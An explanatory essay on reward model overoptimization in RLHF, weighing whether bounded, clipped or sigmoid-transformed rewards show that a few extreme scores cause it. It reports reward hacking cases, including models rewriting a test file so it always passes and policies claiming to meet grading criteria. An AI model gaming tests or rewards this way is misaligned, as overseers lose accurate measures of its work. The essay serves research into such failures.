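# Bounded and transformed rewards as evidence about what causes reward model overoptimization

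## Reward models, the KL penalty and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. They collect judgments on pairs of its responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Then they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the model before this last stage is the base policy.

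The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, is only a stand-in for the quality developers want, called the true reward. Past some point in training, the proxy reward often keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Several teams have reported less overoptimization when they cap or otherwise bound the proxy reward, and these results have encouraged a particular view of its cause. Judging that view requires knowing how a reward model computes its scores and how training uses them.

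### Where the scores come from

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B, for prompt x, comes to

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

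The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Developers add a small linear layer to a language model, which turns its final internal state into a single number, and run the model on both responses of a labelled pair. The loss for that pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's score rises above it. The loss never reaches zero, so the formula sets no upper limit on scores. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

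The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 4 from the score of every response to another therefore leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this in general form: two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt imply the same preference probabilities. A score by itself therefore doesn't show how good a response is, since a poor response to one prompt could score 6 while an excellent response to another scores −2. A trained network does output some definite level for each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine that level. Anyone who wants an absolute number has to choose a zero point, such as the average score of the base policy's responses or the score of one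 particular response to the same prompt.

### The KL penalty

Training does not simply maximize the proxy reward. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the base policy and y is a response that π writes. The KL divergence is the average, over those responses, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the base policy would almost never write. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

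This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to 1. The arbitrary constant from the previous section cancels here too, because it multiplies every term and the total by the same factor.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The base policy writes the ordinary one 99% of the time and the rare one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1 the rare response gets a weight of 0.01 × e², about 0.074, against 0.99 for the ordinary one. With β = 0.25 the multiplier is e⁸, nearly 3,000, and the rare response takes over. Now let the score of 2 be a mistake, so that the true rewards are 0 and −1:

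| Policy | Probability of the rare response | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 97% | 4.3 | 1.94 | −0.97 |

Scores of 100 and 102 would produce the same two optimal policies. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely the rewards are spread.

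### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

The exact solution involves a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for real text, so practitioners use other methods to increase the proxy reward.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method and involves no training. It draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 nats for n = 256. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them.

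*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also applies the exponential formula directly to a finite sample. It draws 8,192 responses per prompt and reweights each by the exponential of its scaled score, as an idealized form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of a score affects the result.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's parameters. The policy generates responses, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts the return at each token, which is the reward still to come less KL penalties. The advantage is the actual return minus the predicted return. PPO raises a token's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO also limits the size of its updates by removing the incentive to move a token's probability much further once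 it has moved by a set fraction in the intended direction. Practitioners call this clipping, but it applies to probability ratios, not to the reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In the form that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give, the advantage of response i is

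Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Subtracting the mean removes the prompt's arbitrary constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Four responses with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. Changing the 1 to 100 leaves these advantages the same. GRPO therefore transforms the reward even without a cap. A variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts only the mean, so the same change makes the advantages 100 times larger.

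### The rise and fall of true reward

Overoptimization is expensive to measure, because plotting true reward over whole training runs would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. In this setup, the smaller model's score is the proxy reward and the gold score is the true reward, by construction.

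Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold reward well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately for each method. Then the gain in gold reward is roughly

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The a term is the early gain, and the b term is a loss that eventually outgrows it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the loss has cancelled the gain. The team chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so its fit there was a prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their decline came later and was gentler. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

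One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy reward is "A sponge". With n = 100, it is a sentence about a tornado, which has a proxy reward of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scores the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge answer at 0.48. With n = 30,000, the top answer is a decent one about potholes, so results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages.

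Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. They warned that this second result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Still, it suggests testing any proposed remedy by comparing policies at equal KL divergence, since a change that only slows the policy down can appear to work.

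This design is limited because it uses a gold model instead of human judgments. It cannot reveal errors that come from labellers misjudging what they want, and the two reward models may share mistakes that people don't make.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer policies when they reran the gold-model design in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a summarization task, gold reward under Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined while proxy reward kept rising. On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters beat human-written reference responses 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% after. On summarization, the win rate of a policy the same size rose from 27.3% to 66.9%, so a policy can get worse late in training and still finish much better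 than it started.

Gold reward sometimes levels off instead of declining. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with β = 0.005 and found that gold reward plateaued while proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attribute the absence of a collapse to the KL penalty. Ono and colleagues saw a decline with a nominally stronger penalty, β = 0.01. The strength of a given β depends on the spread of the rewards, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

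### What could make true reward fall

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Optimizing this proxy does no harm because it still ranks every response correctly. Random error can also be harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high proxy reward still raises the true reward, though not as high as the proxy predicts. A fall in true reward requires some other kind of error. They guessed that optimization moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on, toward responses it scores less reliably. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well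 past the point where it helps.

That guess leaves open what the errors look like. Perhaps the policy finds a few strange responses to which the reward model mistakenly gives enormous scores, and these cause most of the overoptimization. Or perhaps the reward model ranks many ordinary responses in the wrong order, and the modest errors add up over training. A cap on the reward should help a great deal in the first case, but in the second it would leave most of the wrong rankings in place. If a capped reward does reduce overoptimization, is that good evidence that a few extreme scores were the cause?

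## Extreme scores, rare responses and broad misalignment

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of failures from 2-billion-parameter policies trained with PPO on raw proxy rewards. When a user wanted slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy wrote about "architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". When a user wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, another policy praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length and never made the comparison. A normal model would almost never write the slide text, which is gibberish, but it might well write the travel answer, which is fluent and on topic but useless. The score can't be inferred from either text. The gibberish, for example, might have scored far above a decent answer or only slightly above one.

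### Two accounts of the error

Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, do:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + e(x, y).

This assumes that both rewards use the same units. To give the size of a single error a meaning, choose each prompt's arbitrary constant so that the errors average zero over the base policy's responses. The proxy ranks a worse response B above a better response A exactly when

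e(B) − e(A) > r*(A) − r*(B).

A tiny error can therefore reverse the ranking of two responses of nearly equal quality, but ranking gibberish above a good answer takes a large error.

For the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a short formula gives the point at which more optimization does harm. As 1/β rises, the expected true reward changes at the rate

Cov(r*, r) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, e),

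where the variance and covariances are taken over the responses that the trained policy writes at that β. True reward falls once Cov(r*, e) drops below −Var(r*). In words, the policy's worse responses must be overrated by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. A proxy can be accurate on the base policy's responses and still reach this point later. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on the same change: proxy and true reward correlate under the base policy, and the correlation breaks down under optimization.

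The two accounts differ on which responses turn the covariance negative. In the outlier account, a small set of responses does this. The base policy would seldom write them, and they have large positive errors and scores far above its usual range. If this account is right, correcting only those scores would prevent most of the fall in true reward.

If broad misalignment is the cause, the proxy misranks many pairs of ordinary responses, and training moves probability toward the overrated response in each pair. Most of the fall would then remain after the same correction.

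Misranked pairs are common. The reward model that Fu and colleagues trained agreed with the label on about 70% of held-out pairs. Some of the remaining 30% are probably debatable labels, since two of the researchers, judging responses from a related experiment, agreed only 78% of the time. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out, so the broad-misalignment account requires mistakes with a common theme. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one: a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Any model can produce an apology, and a policy can learn to apologize constantly even if apologies don't get enormous scores.

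A few extreme scores can lower true quality as much as broad misalignment can. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses a proxy that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. In the exact solution, each level of quality gets an extra weight equal to the average of exp(spurious part/β) over the base policy's responses at that level. One response with an enormous spurious part can dominate this average, but modest spurious parts shared by most low-quality responses can make it just as large.

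### Four properties

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that hacked responses stand out as outliers across 15 datasets and four language models. They are outliers in a latent space, the reward model's compressed internal representation of a response. This means that they differ from what the fine-tuned model normally writes, but their scores could still be moderate.

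"Extremal Goodhart" concerns unfamiliar responses, whatever their scores, though the name can also be mistaken for a claim about extreme scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term for optimization that leaves the range where proxy and goal correlate and enters regions that behave very differently. Gao and colleagues use it for their guess about why gold reward fell.

Four properties need separating, and a response can have any one of them without the other three:

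- An extreme score. Suppose a reward model happens to give about 30 to every response to one prompt, while responses to other prompts score between −5 and 5. An ordinary response to that prompt has an extreme raw score, although it is common before and after training and may be ranked correctly.
- Rarity under the base policy. The base policy solves a hard mathematics problem once in 100 attempts, and a grader correctly gives solutions 1 and failures 0. After training, the policy solves it almost every time, which is what developers want.
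- Rarity under the trained policy. The base policy often gives a vague one-line answer, the proxy correctly scores it low, and training all but eliminates it.
- A ranking error among the best responses. The base policy writes each of two good answers 30% of the time. The slightly worse one scores 0.72 and the better one 0.70, and both stay common under moderate training.

The extreme-score example relies on comparing different prompts. Within a single prompt, an extreme score does imply that the base policy seldom writes the response, because a common response's score would be part of the normal range. But a response can be rare without having an extreme score.

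### A rare response with an ordinary score

Gans gives an example in which a rare response causes all the harm without an extreme score. A prompt has three possible responses. The base policy writes the first two 49% of the time each. The first has a true reward of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.62, and the second has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.48. The third, which the policy writes 2% of the time, has the lowest true reward (0.4) and the highest proxy reward (0.64). The proxy looks excellent on the base policy's responses, where its correlation with true reward is about 0.88.

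Gans shows that the bad response takes all the probability as β goes to zero. Applying the exponential formula to the same numbers gives the path there:

| Policy | Probability of the best response | Probability of the worst response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 0.86 |
| β = 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.55 |
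| β = 0.002 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

True reward rises and then falls, with all the scores between 0.48 and 0.64. A cap at 0.65 would change nothing, but a cap at 0.62 would prevent the fall, because the best and worst responses would get the same score and the worst would stay rare. So a cap can work even when there are no extreme scores to remove.

The order of the scores is what matters here. In general, maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking if a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the best output, however small the margin (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026). Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with best-of-n sampling, where passing every score through a sigmoid would not have changed which outputs were selected. *Whether or Where?* (2026) accordingly tests for best-of-n hacking with a measure of how proxy and true reward behave together in the tail, which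 stays the same when the scores are transformed.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much harm a proxy reward can do by misranking the best responses. They express true reward as a percentile among the base policy's responses, so it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy reshuffles these values among the responses. No score can therefore be extreme, and at a given β the trained policy has the same KL divergence from the base policy under every reshuffling. When the proxy reverses the order of the top responses, the policy's win rate looks acceptable at low KL divergence but collapses at higher KL divergence. When the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly and misranks the rest, the win rate still approaches the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

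The size of the collapse depends on how much of the top is reversed. If the top tenth is reversed, the response with the highest proxy reward is at the 90th percentile, so the policy loses part of its gain but remains far better than the base policy. If the top half is reversed, the policy returns to the median.

Errors of this kind fit neither account well. They affect only the best responses, which the base policy may rarely produce, but the scores are not extreme. Evidence against one account is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

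### Rare before training, common after it

Whether only a few responses are unusual also depends on when in training they are counted. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed and 0 otherwise, and the true reward was 1 only if the arithmetic was right. A model could therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test.

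The team first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained them with GRPO. Cheating started near zero, but in two of the models it peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, used the same trick almost every time, replacing the test with one that always passes. Llama 3.1-8B received the same fine-tuning but almost never cheated, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a rare hack common.

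Other hacks are common from the start. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of hacked responses from 56.2% to 97.8%, while correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hack was already the policy's most frequent behaviour before training, but the end point looks much like that of *Countdown-Code*, so a count taken late in training cannot show whether a hack was initially rare or common. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that 75.2% of one policy's responses at step 600 contained phrases associated with claiming to meet the grading criteria. Regrading those responses without credit for bare claims cut the policy's overall score from 0.830 to 0.404. This drop shows how much the claims raised the score, but determining whether they were initially rare or common would require their frequency before training.

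A hack could also stay rare throughout training. Suppose the base policy writes some response once in a million attempts and the proxy scores it 1,000. A policy that writes it 1% of the time gains about 10 in average proxy reward for a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that such large gains are possible at small KL divergence when the proxy reward has a heavy enough tail, and note that a bounded reward prevents them. Such a hack would be the clearest example of the outlier account, though the account requires only that the responses be rare under the base policy.

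### From bounded rewards to outliers

The inference from successful transformations to the outlier account has four premises:

1. Transformed rewards reduce overoptimization.
2. They do so by flattening extreme scores.
3. If flattening extreme scores helps, those scores caused the damage.
4. Those scores belong to a few unusual responses.

If all four premises hold, overoptimization comes mainly from a few unusual responses with extreme, mistaken scores. The argument combines claims that different papers make separately, and each premise has some support.

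Experiments directly support Premise 1. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained policies on the log-sigmoid of the centered reward, which is the proxy reward minus the score of a reference response. These policies beat ones trained on raw rewards at every KL divergence compared, according to two separate evaluators. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid of the centered reward kept win rates high in a setting where raw rewards led to a collapse.

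A calculation by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues supports premise 2. It compares two responses that the reward model predicts would beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so training on raw scores would shift the policy by a large amount because of noise. At roughly equal KL divergence, their policy trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very high proxy rewards.

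But it also wrote fewer responses with very low proxy rewards, so part of the benefit may come from improving weak responses. Fu and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which large rewards make PPO's critic unstable. In their experiments, the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic.

Premise 3 is most convincing for a fixed cap. A cap leaves every score below it unchanged, so any benefit must come from changing the scores above it. But those scores need not be extreme, since the cap in Gans's example is at 0.62. A remedy can also work without removing the cause. For example, stopping training early prevents the fall whatever kind of error was responsible.

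Fu and colleagues have more direct evidence that high scores are unreliable. They converted scores into the reward model's implied probability of preferring a response to the reference, and compared this with win rates from a separate judge. The two tracked each other until the implied probability passed about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. That is a centered reward of only 1.4, which many ordinary responses might reach, so the result fits the broad-misalignment account at least as well.

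Premise 4 has some support. Within a prompt, an extreme score by definition implies a rare response, and hacked responses have been found to be outliers in latent space. But a policy can reach extreme scores gradually, by exaggerating an ordinary feature. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes bounded and centered rewards as a way to stop a policy "endlessly optimizing a single exploitable axis". If the axis is length, the reward model may overrate a 300-word answer slightly and a 3,000-word answer enormously. Capping the scores of the longest answers would then help, even though the reward model makes the same mistake on all the others.

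### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations in four kinds of test:

| Test | Outlier account | Broad-misalignment account |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap set above ordinary scores | Most of the fall disappears | Most of the fall remains, unless the cap is low enough to affect ordinary scores |
| Rescaled reward, with every score multiplied by the same factor below 1 | The fall comes later, but a cap works much better | Rescaling works about as well as a cap that slows training equally |
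| Matched-KL comparison of capped and raw rewards | The capped policy has clearly higher true reward | The two policies have similar true reward |
| Reward bounded from the start, such as pass or fail | Little overoptimization | Overoptimization continues |

Rescaling is a useful control only under some conditions. With a KL penalty, it amounts to raising the penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty, and they expected rescaling to make almost no difference in those runs because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the scale of the loss.

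Matched-KL comparisons can also mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move away from the base policy in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. If raw rewards make training noisier, more of the KL divergence of a policy trained on them may come from such changes. That policy may then score worse in the comparison even if it never found a response with an extreme score.

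Rewards bounded from the start give the cleanest test of whether overoptimization requires extreme scores, because a pass-or-fail grader cannot produce them. However, these graders usually judge different tasks than learned reward models do. Overoptimization against a pass-or-fail grader would show that true reward can fall without extreme scores, but not what caused the fall in a run with unbounded scores.

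## What clipping, centering and sigmoid transformations do to a reward

Long before anyone used reinforcement learning to train chatbots, researchers clipped rewards to handle differences in scale, not because they distrusted the rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) used one network design and one set of training settings for seven video games whose scores vary widely in size. During training, it replaced every gain in score with 1 and every loss with −1. This limited the size of the network's errors, so the same learning rate worked across games.

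*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that clipping makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 identical to the agent. The agent then learns to maximize how often it scores, not how much, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) notes. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. But it suits the many Atari games in which collecting rewards of any size is a good strategy, so clipping can improve training even when every reward is correct.

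*Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward formula for Meta's chat models that removes a bound instead of adding one. The formula takes scores between 0 and 1 and applies the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid. The logit has no upper limit, and it turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. The formula then "whitens" (standardizes) the results. The developers wanted more stable training and a proper balance with the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also cite stability, but as a reason for adding a bound.

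### The transformations

In the formulas below, r is the proxy reward and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The mean μ, standard deviation s, minimum and maximum are running values, updated during training as new rewards come in.

| Transformation | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | min(r, c) | At most c |
| Running clip | r, but at least μ − s and at most μ + s | An interval that moves during training |
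| Standardization | (r − μ)/s | Unlimited |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 0 to 1 |
| Reference subtraction | r − r_ref | Unlimited |
| Sigmoid reward | σ(r − r_ref) | 0 to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid reward | log σ(r − r_ref) | Below 0 |
| Quantile | Share of the base policy's responses to the prompt that score r or less | 0 to 1 |

Fu and colleagues tested all of these except the quantile and plain reference subtraction. When there are several reference responses, they compute the sigmoid reward against each and average the results.

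The running clip is a weaker limit than it seems because its ceiling rises with the policy's mean reward, so the clipped reward can keep climbing throughout a run. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 3. If the mean later rises to 4 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 6.

With min-max rescaling, one extreme score changes the reward for every other response. If the scores so far range from −4 to 6, responses that score 2 and 4 get rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. After a single response scores 16, the same two scores give 0.3 and 0.4, so the gap between them is halved for the rest of the run.

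### What leaves the optimum or the ranking unchanged

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy in KL-penalized training. Subtracting a reference reward on its own therefore leaves that policy unchanged, though Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that centering can reduce the noise in policy updates.

Centering does matter when a nonlinear transformation such as the sigmoid follows it. Suppose two responses score 8 and 10, and a reference response scores 8. With centering, the sigmoid gives 0.50 and 0.88. Without centering, it gives 0.9997 and 0.99995, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. The human comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, so lowering all three scores by 10 would fit the comparisons equally well. The uncentered sigmoid would then give 0.12 and 0.50, while the centered one would still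 give 0.50 and 0.88.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant. Standardization subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation s, so if both stay fixed, it is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a coefficient of β·s. Min-max rescaling divides by the range, so its equivalent coefficient is β times the range. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20, a β of 0.01 acts like 0.02 under standardization and 0.2 under min-max rescaling. Any advantage of min-max rescaling over standardization might therefore come from a much stronger KL penalty rather than its bounds. If these statistics are updated during training, the effective penalty also changes over time.

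Under GRPO neither transformation has this effect, because the advantage formula already removes any constant and any scale.

A strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n selects the same response as it would with the original reward. This applies to the sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards because all n responses to a prompt share the same reference score.

For the same reason, these transformations cannot correct a wrong ranking. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Skywork V1, a popular reward model, to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The model gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Sock stays ahead after any strictly increasing transformation, although the size of his lead can change.

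When two or more rewards are added together, transforming them first can change how responses rank. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, and the other has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw centered rewards both add up to 4.39, so an excellent score on one property fully compensates for a mediocre score on the other. The log-sigmoid rewards add up to log 0.81 for the balanced response and log 0.45 for the uneven one, so best-of-n would choose the balanced response. The transformation can therefore improve best-of-n with combined rewards without changing how each reward model ranks responses.

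### Transformations that create ties

A cap gives every response above the ceiling the same reward, so it is not strictly increasing, and best-of-n needs another rule to choose among those responses. Viswanathan and colleagues create ties deliberately because they think reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good answers. On the Wimbledon prompt, for example, the answer naming Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3, 18 points above the answer naming Farah, although both are correct.

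One simple method they compare clips the 20% of rewards in the tails. Another gives each response 1 if it scores above the median and 0 otherwise. Their own method runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then clusters responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and replaces each score with the rank of its cluster (1, 2, 3 and so on).

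For Skywork V1, the team set the tolerance at 10 points. If the uncertainty is small, Farah and Sock fall in the same group, which removes the wrong preference between them. But that group would also contain Martina Hingis, another wrong answer, and Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's doubles partner. Treating answers as tied can remove a mistaken preference, but it can't rank the right answer first, and it can also remove correct preferences.

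### The sigmoid and log-sigmoid curves

A raw reward has a slope of 1 everywhere, so each extra point counts the same. At a centered reward of z, the sigmoid reward has a slope of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the log-sigmoid reward has a slope of 1 − σ(z).

| Centered reward | Sigmoid reward | Slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
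| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Well above the reference, the two curves differ by a nearly constant amount. At a centered reward of 5, a small increase in the raw reward raises either curve by only about 1/150 as much.

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid differ below the reference. The sigmoid flattens there too, so a bad response and a terrible one get almost the same reward. The log-sigmoid is bounded only above. Its slope approaches 1 as scores fall, so far below the reference it keeps almost the full gap between raw scores. With Djokovic's answer as the reference, Farah and Sock have centered rewards of −18.0 and −17.5. Their sigmoid rewards are both practically 0, so training would barely favour Sock. Their log-sigmoid rewards are still −18.0 and −17.5, which fully preserves the reward model's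 mistake of scoring Sock higher.

The reference determines which part of the log-sigmoid curve training uses. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set it at the estimated 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt, which they treat as a good response that the model can achieve. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the average base-policy response scores about 2 below the reference, where the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.88. Training therefore rewards improvement strongly until responses become good, and much less afterwards. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

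Fu and colleagues instead draw reference responses from the base policy. The policy's centered rewards therefore start around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

A reference that is too low flattens both curves too early. If the reference is too high, the log-sigmoid reward becomes almost the same as the raw reward, while the sigmoid reward becomes almost constant and gives the policy little to learn from.

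### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did not arrive at the log-sigmoid by looking for a curve that flattens. They began with a goal, which was to sample from the base policy but keep only good responses, where "good" means that a judge would prefer the response to the reference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response under this target is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · P(y beats the reference).

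Now suppose that training maximizes some transformed reward u with β = 1. In the exact solution, the probability of each response is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)).

The two expressions match if exp(u) equals the probability of beating the reference, so u must be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

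For other values of β, the same reward leads to a policy that weights each response by the probability raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, this is like keeping a response only if ten independent judges all prefer it to the reference. A response with a 50% chance of winning each comparison would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, and one with a 99% chance would pass 90% of the time.

This also explains the factors of about 10 and 1.01 in the team's comparison of two responses, which have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. With β = 1, the raw reward weights each response by exp(r − r_ref), which equals its odds of winning. Those odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so the second response gets about 10 times the weight of the first. The log-sigmoid reward weights each response by its probability of winning, so the second gets only about 1.01 times the weight.

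Smaller values of β enlarge both numbers. With the β = 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in training, the exact solutions for the log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards would both favour the second response by a factor of about 6, while the solution for the raw reward would favour it by a factor of roughly 10²⁰⁰. Real training stops far short of these exact solutions, but the calculation shows that when the KL penalty is weak, tiny differences near the top of a transformed reward's range can still shift the policy.

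The derivation does not assume that the reward model makes mistakes. Even with a perfect reward model, the log-sigmoid reward would produce a different policy from the raw reward, because it favors responses that reliably beat the reference over responses with the highest possible scores. If users mostly want answers that are good enough, that could be a better goal in itself. Better results from the log-sigmoid reward could then come partly from the change of goal, and would not by themselves show that the extreme scores were wrong.

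### The sigmoid reward as a preference probability

The sigmoid reward is simpler to interpret because it is the estimated probability that a response beats the reference, rather than the logarithm of that probability. Its average over the policy's responses is therefore the policy's predicted win rate, which is why Fu and colleagues call the method Preference As Reward.

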